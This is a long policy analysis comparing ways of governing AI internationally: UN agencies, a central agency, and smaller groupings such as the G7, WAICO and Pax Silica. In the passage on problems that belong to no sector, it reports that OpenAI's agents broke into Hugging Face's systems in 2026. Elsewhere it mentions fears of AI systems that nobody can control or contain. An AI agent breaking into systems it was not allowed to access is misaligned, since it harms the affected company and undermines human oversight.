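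They still prefer strengthening this weak complex to building a central agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In their view, a fixed mandate would soon be out of date, and such an agency would need unprecedented access to private companies. They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make nuclear material controllable. This is less convincing for frontier models, which depend on advanced chips that few firms can make. Their political argument is stronger. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, when they were creating many international institutions, and it gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a repeat unlikely. In a regime complex, work can continue in one forum while another is stuck, as they think it has in climate policy.

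Strengthening the complex would mean agreeing on targets, sharing information, forming partnerships and finding ways to settle conflicts between institutions. Roberts and colleagues put most weight on an authoritative expert body that could develop common goals for everyone else. They wanted the UN to provide this body but doubted that it could, so they proposed the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, as a stopgap. They were too pessimistic about the UN, because the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel the next year. However, the panel can hardly set common goals, because it is allowed to supply evidence but not to recommend policy.

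Cameron Kerry and his co-authors at Brookings are the most satisfied with the current arrangement. They compare AI governance to the internet, which runs on standards from many loosely connected organizations and has no central authority. They regard two bodies doing the same job as a natural experiment that shows which approach works. In their main example, the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD then developed a way for companies to report on how they apply the code, and by early 2025 another 49 governments had joined a group supporting it.

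Kerry and his colleagues see the UN mainly as an organizer of efforts to give poorer countries access to AI, and they expect other bodies to do most of the work. They also admit a drawback in their comparison with the internet: its open network spread harmful material quickly, and engineers had to add security and privacy later. Their argument is good support for decentralized governance but only modest support for UN agencies.

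A Brookings forum returned to the UN's role in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that one speaker, anonymous under the meeting's rules, saw the UN as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating institutions through their existing relationships rather than producing new frameworks. Klein and Patrick had warned in 2024 that a regime complex might lack such a conductor. The comparison is attractive, but musicians in an orchestra have agreed to play the same piece, and the Secretary-General cannot instruct the UN's own agencies, let alone the G7. Others at the meeting found the UN's path forward unclear and expected little from that September's General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

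| Source | What the system consists of | Part for the UN agencies | State of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination | UN treaties, standards and institutions | Central | Strong foundation with gaps |
| Carnegie Endowment | Several institutions for each of four functions | Shared principles and standards for their own fields | Still emerging in 2024 |
| Roberts and colleagues | International organizations, standards bodies and industry groups | One part among many | Weak but worth strengthening |
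| Brookings | A network with the G7 and OECD as leading hubs | Mainly wider access to AI | Useful already, and unfinished |

### What the case assumes

The agencies can govern AI together only if their old mandates extend to new technology, they cooperate, and their guidance is widely adopted despite having no legal force.

Existing mandates can cover new problems, sometimes well beyond those they were written for. An optional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child deals with child pornography, and the committee that oversees it published guidelines in 2019. The guidelines never mention AI, but they encourage states to outlaw "representations of non-existing children", which makes them directly relevant to deepfakes. Agencies can also update rules without starting again. The ITU can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks, and amendments to the ILO's Maritime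 Labour Convention can apply to members that do not opt out. This approach works well when a treaty already describes the harm, but less well when the conduct itself is new, such as the way a company tests a general-purpose model.

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination cites cybersecurity as a precedent for cooperation between agencies. The ITU helps countries set up teams to respond to computer incidents, the UN's drugs and crime office handles cybercrime, the human rights office handles rights, and the disarmament office deals with attacks by states. On AI, the ITU and UNESCO share the secretariat of the Global Dialogue with two offices of the central UN, according to the United Nations (2026). These examples show that agencies can divide work and organize a meeting together. Writing a single set of requirements for a general-purpose model would be harder, because at least one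 agency would have to set aside its own draft.

The assumption about soft law is the weakest. Supporters often cite ICAO, which cannot punish anyone but whose standards governments write into national law. Those standards are firmer than most guidance on AI, because states must follow them or formally declare that they differ, and American regulators can keep a country's flights out of US airspace if it falls short. AI ethics recommendations carry no such duty or penalty. Roberts and colleagues describe how governments can agree on a principle but apply it differently: every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet the EU took this to require banning facial recognition technology while China permits systems that recognize ethnicity. Some agency guidance has still reached national policy. Scotland, for example, built UNICEF's advice on AI and children into its AI strategy.

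### The objection that the UN is judging itself

The White Paper was bound to find merit in the UN's work because UN entities filled in the survey and a working group led by the ITU and UNESCO wrote up the answers. It calls UNESCO's own Recommendation a "gold standard". The group said it was not assessing the instruments' quality or comparing them with those of other organizations. The survey shows what agencies think they can offer, but not what health ministries looked for and failed to find, because no health ministry was asked.

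This objection damages some of the claims more than others. Anyone can check that a treaty exists and what it says, so the inventory doesn't depend on the UN's good faith, but calling it a "strong foundation" is a judgment that does. The working group also made several awkward admissions, including that there was no internationally coordinated way for people harmed by AI to seek redress and that hundreds of principles had appeared without effective accountability.

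Support from outside the UN strengthens the case less than it might. Klein and Patrick, and Roberts and colleagues, also prefer several institutions to one, but they do not endorse the UN's opinion of its own instruments. The Brookings researchers may have an interest of their own, since Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, and large AI companies may well prefer a loose network to a strong regulator. Brookings says that donations do not influence its findings. It is sensible to judge each argument separately from its source.

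### Whether the system works now or could work

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that UN agencies could form a working system with the claim that they already do. The first is plausible, because the agencies have expertise, nearly universal membership and, in a few fields, recent rules. The second is much harder to defend, and few of its apparent supporters actually make it. Even the White Paper's recommendations say only that an ecosystem of separate functions "could" deliver effective governance.

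The best argument for the stronger claim is that the agencies provide what governments most want. The organizers of the Global Dialogue received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The agencies most readily train officials and advise ministries, and nearly all the entities in the White Paper's survey considered this work a top priority. By that standard, the system may already serve its members tolerably well, since a ministry that wants help drafting an AI strategy can get it from several agencies. But most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they could be satisfied even if no one were dealing with the risks that the other groups ranked first.

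Member states have also identified gaps. In response, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes six results for the Dialogue, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, a mechanism to make national regulations compatible, and a paper on options for institutional coherence. The center expected this work to take the Dialogue's first two sessions.

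## The case that they form a patchwork and need a centre

The best-known critique of the present arrangement comes from the UN's AI Advisory Body, whose members came from companies, universities and civil society as well as governments. They found a "global governance deficit" and described the existing norms and institutions as a patchwork "full of gaps", which they grouped into representation, coordination and implementation. They took their list of UN instruments from the survey behind the White Paper, in which UN officials had found a strong foundation, but they also looked at initiatives outside the UN.

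### The gaps of 2024

To measure representation, the Advisory Body picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN that span more than one region. Among them were the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministerial statement and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries, the members of the G7, were party to all seven initiatives, and 118 countries were party to none. The missing countries are very unevenly spread:

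| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

One of the seven initiatives was the G7's own, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. The count also leaves out regional work, UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, on which all 118 countries had a vote. The figure is therefore good evidence that rich countries' clubs exclude most of the world, but weak evidence against the UN agencies. If anything, it supports doing more at the UN, through the agencies or something new.

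Members of the Advisory Body thought UN agencies had responded to AI field by field, "without an overarching strategy". None of the 29 AI-specific documents that the Advisory Body took from the UN's survey was binding at the time. No agency could deal with AI comprehensively, because each has a specific mandate and usually works with one kind of ministry. Standards bodies outside the UN had no global mechanism for coordinating and no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety".

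The third gap was implementation. Compliance with AI principles often depends on goodwill, and many governments lack the means to act on what they have endorsed. The Advisory Body estimated that giving poorer countries a basic level of AI skills, data and computing would cost between $350 million and $1 billion a year. It found no fund of that size. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which pays for development work, had opened a stream for digital projects in 2023. That stream had financed one project, with $250,000 split between the ITU and the UN Development Programme.

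### What governments took up

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year;
- a standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and to find what is missing;
- a network of training centres that would also share computing power and data;
- a global fund to pay for computing, data and testing tools;
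- a framework of common principles for the data used to train AI;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 created only the first two and cut the dialogue to one meeting a year. Governments thus chose the two items that produce information and discussion. They postponed the items that would have moved money or computing power, as well as the office meant to act as "glue".

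The Advisory Body declined to recommend an international AI agency, although its terms of reference had raised the possibility. Its consultations suggested that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organization. Its members also limited themselves to what governments could realistically achieve within a year. The decision was therefore partly a judgment about the politics of 2024 and does not show that an agency would be useless. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the body, said at the launch that no agency was needed for now, but "it's not saying that we would never need something like that" (ABC News, *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*).

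The Advisory Body named some developments that might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It conceded that if the world waits for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to wait, since new international bodies take years to build.

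Pressure for something stronger has grown since. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of checking its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted them to use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to build this cooperation, but neither body has oversight powers.

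### Harm that crosses borders

Tony Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* (2026) that the patchwork can itself create or worsen harm. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. One of his examples is cancer-detection software trained on data from high-income countries. The data lack darker skin tones and the disease patterns of other regions, so the software misdiagnoses patients in the global South.

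Oweke does not follow the example through the regulators, but the difficulty he has in mind is presumably that a patient whose tumour went unnoticed has no obvious place to complain. The authority in the developer's country may have properly approved the software for patients there, and it has no duty to patients abroad. The authority in the patient's country is responsible for the patient, but it may know little about how the company built the product and have no power over the company. If one country has binding rules and the other only voluntary guidance, the two may also disagree about who should have tested what.

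However, the misdiagnosis comes from the training data. It would still happen if every country had the same rules, unless those rules required testing on local patients, and an importing country could require such tests on its own. The example therefore better supports the claim that differing standards make the harm worse, because there is no shared rule on who must investigate and who must pay. It does not show that they cause the harm. It is also unclear that a new body is needed. The WHO already has guidance on AI medical devices, but no government or company in the patient's case has a duty to follow it.

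Oweke's other main example, the use of AI for lie detection and identity checks on asylum seekers in Europe, has a similar weakness. Europe has some of the most detailed AI legislation anywhere, so a shortage of standards cannot be the whole explanation. He also asks for fairly little. At a minimum, he wants the UN to broker agreements between countries in areas such as health and food security, and at most, to be a starting point for enforceable law. Much of that could be done without changing the agencies.

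### Six trade-offs

More coordination can mean anything from a small office to a powerful agency, so Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade, under the WTO, is near the centralised end, and the environment is nearer the decentralised end. They use the history of such fields to work out what would be gained and lost by centralising AI governance further.

The main attraction of a central body is political power. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for more damaging chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had the authority to settle the conflict between the two goals, and governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for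 fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues count this power in favour of centralisation. But an equally powerful AI body might discourage the WHO or the ILO from writing rules that their own fields need.

A centre could also be easier for countries to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, reports and secretariats, have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion, which strains rich and poor countries alike. This favours a centre for AI only if it replaces some of the existing meetings. The Global Dialogue was added to the agencies' own events, so for now small foreign ministries have one more meeting to prepare for.

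Central institutions are slow to build, which counts against them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% tariff cut in eight months, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. That comparison overstates the effect of having more parties, since the later round also produced TRIPS and the WTO. The UN's AI work has also been slow. Seventeen months passed between the publication of the Advisory Body's report and the appointment of the Scientific Panel's members.

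A central body may be brittle, either unable to adapt to new problems or prone to influence from the industry it deals with. Cihon and colleagues cite the ILO, which had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s, and the WHO, which faced accusations of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Both already work on AI, so brittleness is a danger with or without a centre, though a failure at the centre would do more damage. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation can reduce the risk.

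Cihon and colleagues also conclude that a central body will probably have to either limit its membership or weaken its rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without a vote in the Senate, and the United States later left anyway. Earlier, a smaller group, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, had obtained voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. For AI, this trade-off may be the most serious objection to a central body, because the few states where the leading developers are based have the most to lose from strict rules, and if those states stayed out, the rules would not cover the developers they were mainly meant for.

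Forum shopping mostly served rich countries in the dispute over intellectual property, but it has also helped campaigners. When campaigners and some governments lost patience with the UN's forum on conventional weapons, they negotiated elsewhere and produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans landmines. A single compulsory forum would have prevented both the rich countries and the landmine campaigners from going elsewhere. Negotiations on AI have also changed forum. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the G7 rejected it the next year after an American veto, and negotiations moved to the OECD.

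The history of policy coordination is just as ambiguous. A strong centre gives states one place to settle conflicts, but the WTO grew out of a general tariff agreement and many regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties. A patchwork can therefore develop into a centre, and a hopeful observer could see the agencies' AI work as an early stage of that process. In trade, the process took decades and included long periods of inaction, which would be far too slow for frontier AI.

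Cihon and colleagues did not take a side for or against a centre, so they advised monitoring the existing bodies first. A badly designed centre could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would be hard to replace. Governments that have paid for one AI agency are unlikely to build a second, so a weak agency would block a better one, and a public failure would discredit later proposals. Cihon and colleagues also suspected that structure might be the wrong thing to fix, since leading powers that do not want limits on a technology would still disagree inside a new organization.

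### Designs for a central body

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review by Maas and Villalobos that found 47 proposals for AI institutions and grouped the institutions by function. UN bodies now perform some of these functions. The Scientific Panel works on scientific consensus, the Global Dialogue plays a small part in building political consensus, and the agencies help to spread access to AI. The UN does almost nothing to enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies, and the main designs differ mostly in how much of this work they would take on.

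| Design | Main functions | What it would add to the agencies | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Inspecting developers, verifying compliance, reporting breaches | Direct access to the companies that build models | Software is hard to inspect, and rival states would have to consent |
| Certification body modelled on ICAO | Setting safety standards, auditing national regulators | A penalty for governments that ignore standards | Many countries have no AI regulator to audit |
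| Stronger UN platform | Aligning the agencies' agendas, sharing warnings, later some oversight | A common agenda and an emergency channel | The General Assembly cannot give the agencies orders |

The IAEA checks nuclear sites under safeguards agreements that 182 states have signed, backed by the threat of Security Council action. In return, members get help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI equivalent might inspect the companies and data centres behind the most capable models and give other countries access to AI in return for taking part. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that the IAEA model is popular, but that most analyses also stress its limits. Critics point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the leading role of private companies in AI, and the absence of any shared alarm like the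 one that followed Hiroshima.

Software is much harder to track than uranium, so inspectors would probably have to track advanced chips instead. Hatz cites research suggesting that verification might then be no harder than it has been for nuclear weapons. But chips do not give off radiation, so a hidden stock of them would be harder to detect than hidden uranium. Controls on chips also provide no way to recall a trained model once its developer has released it.

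The political precedent for a central AI agency is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and some scholars Hatz reviews conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI agency that locked in the current ranking of companies and countries would probably meet the same suspicion.

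A body modelled on ICAO would work through governments, writing safety standards and auditing national regulators. Countries could refuse AI products from places whose regulators failed the audit. In aviation, this system lets an aircraft from New York land in Geneva without a new safety audit, which gives every government a strong reason to comply. The UN agencies would gain a great deal, because ignoring their voluntary standards on health or transport would then have consequences. The Advisory Body pointed out, however, that aviation has an established network of national regulators and that civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, neither of which is true of general-purpose AI.

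Governments might get part of the effect without a treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another, and the reputation of a country or company that falls short suffers. The Advisory Body considered this a useful template for AI. It is probably easier to copy than ICAO, but its G7 origins would not appeal to the 118 countries left out of the sampled initiatives.

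The most detailed plan for a centre within the UN comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose writing team came mostly from research institutes in Beijing. It proposes a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The platform would first bring the agencies' separate agendas together, and would also share information about risks and help organize emergency responses. Over time it would gain some authority over implementation, and international conventions could gradually create obligations for member states. Five of the document's listed leads and contributors, including co-lead Zeng Yi, had sat on the Advisory Body, which proposed a much lighter office in 2024.

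The early stages of this plan look feasible, since they require a modest budget and a request that the agencies cooperate. The later ones are harder, because the Assembly cannot bind the agencies and a convention with real obligations would face a choice between broad membership and strong commitments. The World Internet Conference paper says very little about how to persuade a state that would rather stay out.

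### Whether a centre would close the gaps

A new central body would reliably fill only the gaps that exist because no institution has the job. Work may also go undone because the responsible institution lacks money or because powerful governments prefer it that way, so gaps do not by themselves show that a centre would fill them.

The representation gap exists mostly because richer countries chose to form their own groups. The 118 countries left out of those groups already have seats in the ITU and most other UN agencies. The groups could keep meeting after a centre opened, so a centre with universal membership would help the excluded countries only if important decisions moved there, and the groups' members would have to agree to that.

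Implementation depends largely on money. The Secretary-General has sent the General Assembly a report on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building, according to the World Internet Conference. Xinhua reported that participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of processors. The Advisory Body had suggested something similar two years earlier. A well-financed fund would do more for these countries than a headquarters, and it could distribute its money through the agencies.

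The case for a centre looks strongest on coordination, where the lack of one plausibly causes the problem. Even so, the remedy might be as small as the AI office that the Advisory Body proposed, with a few staff on loan from the agencies. Such an office could spot duplicated work and conflicting definitions. It could not force an agency to give way, but neither could a much larger body unless governments changed the agencies' founding treaties.

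The case for a new institution is strongest for problems that belong to no sector, and frontier AI is the main example. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident fell outside sectors such as health, labour and shipping, and no UN agency had a clear duty to receive a report of it or warn other countries. The Advisory Body had suggested that governments share such incidents at the policy dialogue, but a two-day annual meeting is poorly suited to urgent warnings. Guterres asked in Barbados for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A small centre that collected reports and passed them on quickly would do a new job without directing any agency, though it would depend on the willingness of companies and governments to report.

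According to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, the main finding of the Scientific Panel's preliminary report is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities and that evidence may reach policymakers too late to act on. This strengthens the case for a body with real powers, but it also makes a long negotiation riskier. Governments could start with incident reporting and add inspection or certification later, much as the trade system grew, though they might stop after the first step.

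## The case for governing AI outside the UN

Governments could also leave the hardest questions about AI to groups much smaller than the UN. Supporters of this approach usually accept that UN agencies should train officials and widen access to AI, but they do not want a body of 193 members to write the rules or coordinate the rules that others write. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI altogether.

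### Why a smaller group might do better

In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024) criticized a leaked draft of the Advisory Body's report. The Advisory Body had treated the G7's presence in all seven of its sampled initiatives as a sign of a problem. Kerry thought it made sense, because AI has advanced most in those countries, so they have the most urgent need to act and the means to do it. He also argued that like-minded groups move faster and achieve more concrete results than a body whose members want very different things. Definitions that the OECD developed, for example, later entered EU law and General Assembly resolutions, which is good evidence that a small group's work can spread without a central authority.

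Kerry also pointed out that most of the data about AI are available only to a fairly small group of experts, whereas climate scientists can draw on a vast record of observations. He favoured global cooperation but thought the Advisory Body had given little reason for global governance. He accepted that a UN AI office might be useful as a facilitator, and he considered the UN's broad membership a decisive advantage in development work.

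Nabil (2023) makes a related argument in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, written for a Washington think tank. The American, Chinese and Russian governments probably all agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but they do not agree on which AI risks matter most. Nabil therefore expected a global AI agency to struggle with its members' competing priorities. He preferred that like-minded countries or a consortium run any shared AI safety research centre, and that the UN focus on fields where it has experience, such as arms control and technical standards.

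There is good reason to worry that UN bodies that decide by consensus will adopt only what the most reluctant of 193 members accepts. In some UN agencies, a majority can outvote a reluctant member. But a state that loses a vote at the ILO can decline to ratify the treaty, so a strict rule adopted by majority may still not bind the country that matters most.

The claim about speed has held up less well. Kerry gave four examples of concrete results: the EU was implementing its AI Act, Canada was debating a law, American agencies were carrying out President Biden's order on AI, and a panel appointed by Britain had produced a first scientific report. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Canadian bill lapsed the same month. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Only the scientific report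 has avoided a setback of this kind. A small group can act quickly because few governments have to agree, but this also means that one election can undo much of its work.

The strongest point is that the states with frontier developers matter most, but this does not specifically favour like-minded groups. China has some of the leading developers and belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, though it took part in the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. American and Chinese officials also discussed AI risk bilaterally in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Watson (2024) called that meeting candid and constructive in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*. A group chosen for its influence over frontier AI would look more like the participants in those meetings than like the G7.

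### What the United States rejects

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

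In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He warned that centralized control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue, which had not yet held its Geneva session, maintain an atmosphere of fear.

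Part of this position is compatible with what UN agencies do. Kratsios favours updating existing frameworks to make rules for particular uses and sectors, and the UNECE's regulations for driverless vehicles fit that fairly well. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, though the administration had not decided how, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms,'* (2026).

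But Washington only partly shares Kerry's preference for networks of allies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also criticized international efforts that had produced vague "codes of conduct", and it listed the G7 and the OECD alongside the UN and the ITU. Yet the G7's code of conduct for AI developers is one of Kerry's main examples of what small groups can achieve. The administration also wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios tried to do this by shrinking the bodies' role, when the United States could have led within them.

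American policy has changed since March 2024, when the United States, under President Biden, led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and it may change again. An institution designed only around the current administration's objections could look badly designed after the next election.

### The American part in the Global Dialogue

The United States attended the Geneva meeting in July 2026, but at a low level. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. The meeting drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

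Strickland spoke on the second day, mostly about the benefits of adopting AI quickly. On security, she argued that companies know how AI is developing and governments do not, so only voluntary cooperation between them is agile enough to work. In the UN's transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she did not repeat Kratsios's rejection of global governance or mention the UN or its Scientific Panel.

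Her premise is plausible, but her conclusion does not follow from it. If companies know much more than governments, that is also a reason to require them to disclose what they know, because voluntary cooperation works less well when a company has something embarrassing to report.

### American withdrawals from UN bodies

The United States has also been leaving some of the agencies. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to stop taking part in and funding 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The exits from the WHO and UNESCO began earlier, under separate decisions.

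The US health department announced on 22 January 2026 that the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) was complete (HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026)). Its stated reasons concerned Covid-19, stalled reforms and political influence. The WHO disputes that the exit is complete, because the United States owes $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. American money had covered about 20% of the agency's operating budget (CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*). Lawrence Gostin, an expert on health treaties, also argues that only Congress can take the country out, because it joined through an act of Congress (Fortune's *United States fully withdraws from WHO United Nations health agency* (2026)).

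It is unclear how much of the lost money would have gone to the WHO's work on AI. Guidance costs little compared with vaccination campaigns, so losing the money may matter less than losing the American regulators, who oversee many of the companies that the WHO's advice on medical AI is meant for.

The United States is leaving UNESCO for the third time (NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*). It announced the decision in July 2025, and the exit takes effect at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's existing AI work should survive the exit fairly well, because the agency adopted its Recommendation on AI ethics while the United States was not a member. New work is more vulnerable to the exit. UNESCO's director-general said in Geneva that the agency was considering a new global instrument to protect children in the age of AI (the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*).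 The United States will have no vote on it, although American companies make many of the chatbots that children use.

The January order did not include the ITU, the UN's main body for technical standards on AI, and the United States remains a member. The ITU may still lose some of its standards work, since Kratsios announced an American initiative for industry-led standards on AI agents, and ITU members are drafting their own standards on the same subject.

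The 66 organizations covered by the US withdrawal order include the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. Neither is central to AI governance, so the direct loss is small. But the IPCC is the best-known model for the Scientific Panel, and the order shows that a government can withdraw from a scientific body even when that body only assesses evidence.

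These exits weaken the claim that Washington objects only to centralized control, because the WHO is the kind of sector agency that Kratsios's reasoning would seem to favour. Without the United States, an agency can still advise poorer countries, but it will find it harder to learn what American developers are doing or to persuade them to follow its advice.

### China's alternative

China publicly supports the UN and is also building its own organization, WAICO. At the Global Dialogue, its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026). Less than two weeks later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO.

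Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded WAICO and 14 other AI instruments and institutions to work out what WAICO would add. They recorded whether membership depended on shared values, ability or region, or was open to every state. They scored formality by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

The bodies that screen members for shared values also leaned toward rights and safety. None of the eight Western-led bodies made development its central concern, while six of the other seven did. WAICO plans to fill the gap this leaves by being open to all and putting sovereignty and development first. Governments that want computing power and training, but dislike being asked about their political systems, have had few options outside the UN, which helps explain WAICO's appeal.

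The study has several limits, most of which Guey and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test whether different coders would give the same scores. They chose the two main dimensions in advance, and they coded 15 of more than a hundred cases. They judged WAICO's position from its stated plans, but several of the others from finished legal texts. Founding statements tend to be broad and generous, so the comparison may make WAICO look better than it is.

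The orientation score can also be the same for a body that stresses everything and one that stresses nothing, because it subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety from the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. The UN's panel and dialogue scored zero even though they received the highest mark for development. WAICO therefore fills a narrower gap than the chart suggests, and differs from the UN largely by leaving out its emphasis on human rights.

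Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would mainly attract developing countries missing from Western-led bodies. The signing in July supports this only in part. Participants at the Brookings forum said that there were few high-level signatories, mostly large emerging economies, and that they included few African countries and no Western ones. Most African countries belonged to none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, so WAICO should have done best in Africa. The participants also saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and some thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

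WAICO could still become useful to its members. Guey and colleagues think it will most likely work as a caucus, in which developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. That would add to the UN's work, but WAICO would compete with the UN if governments began sending their ministers and money to WAICO in Shanghai instead.

### Pax Silica

The closest American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in June 2026. Helberg urged countries there to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to new technology without building every part of the supply chain at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

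| | Pax Silica | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China | UN member states |
| Participation by July 2026 | 24 signatories | 29 signatory states | 163 delegations |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains | Access to AI and development | Discussion of AI governance |
| Commitments | Non-binding declaration | Few clear ones so far | None |

Pax Silica has some money. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that speeds shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama. This could help the members, but it is trade policy and sets no safety requirements for frontier models. Several people at the Brookings forum wondered what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap.

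Members also remain dependent on Washington. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. By July, American diplomats had been instructed to rebut talk of a "kill switch" over other countries' AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. A small group led by the country where the developers are based can act, but its other members have little protection when that country changes its policy.

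### Who is left out

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Geneva meeting that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few". Kerry replies that the smaller groups are more open than the Advisory Body's count implied. He listed 19 countries from the global South that took part in at least one of the OECD, its partner bodies, the G7's wider circle and the Bletchley summit. But only three of the 19 are African, and taking part in a summit does not mean a country helped write its declaration.

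The exclusion matters because it affects which problems people look for. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told delegates about machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software had translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A G7 working group could find such errors but would have little reason to look for them.

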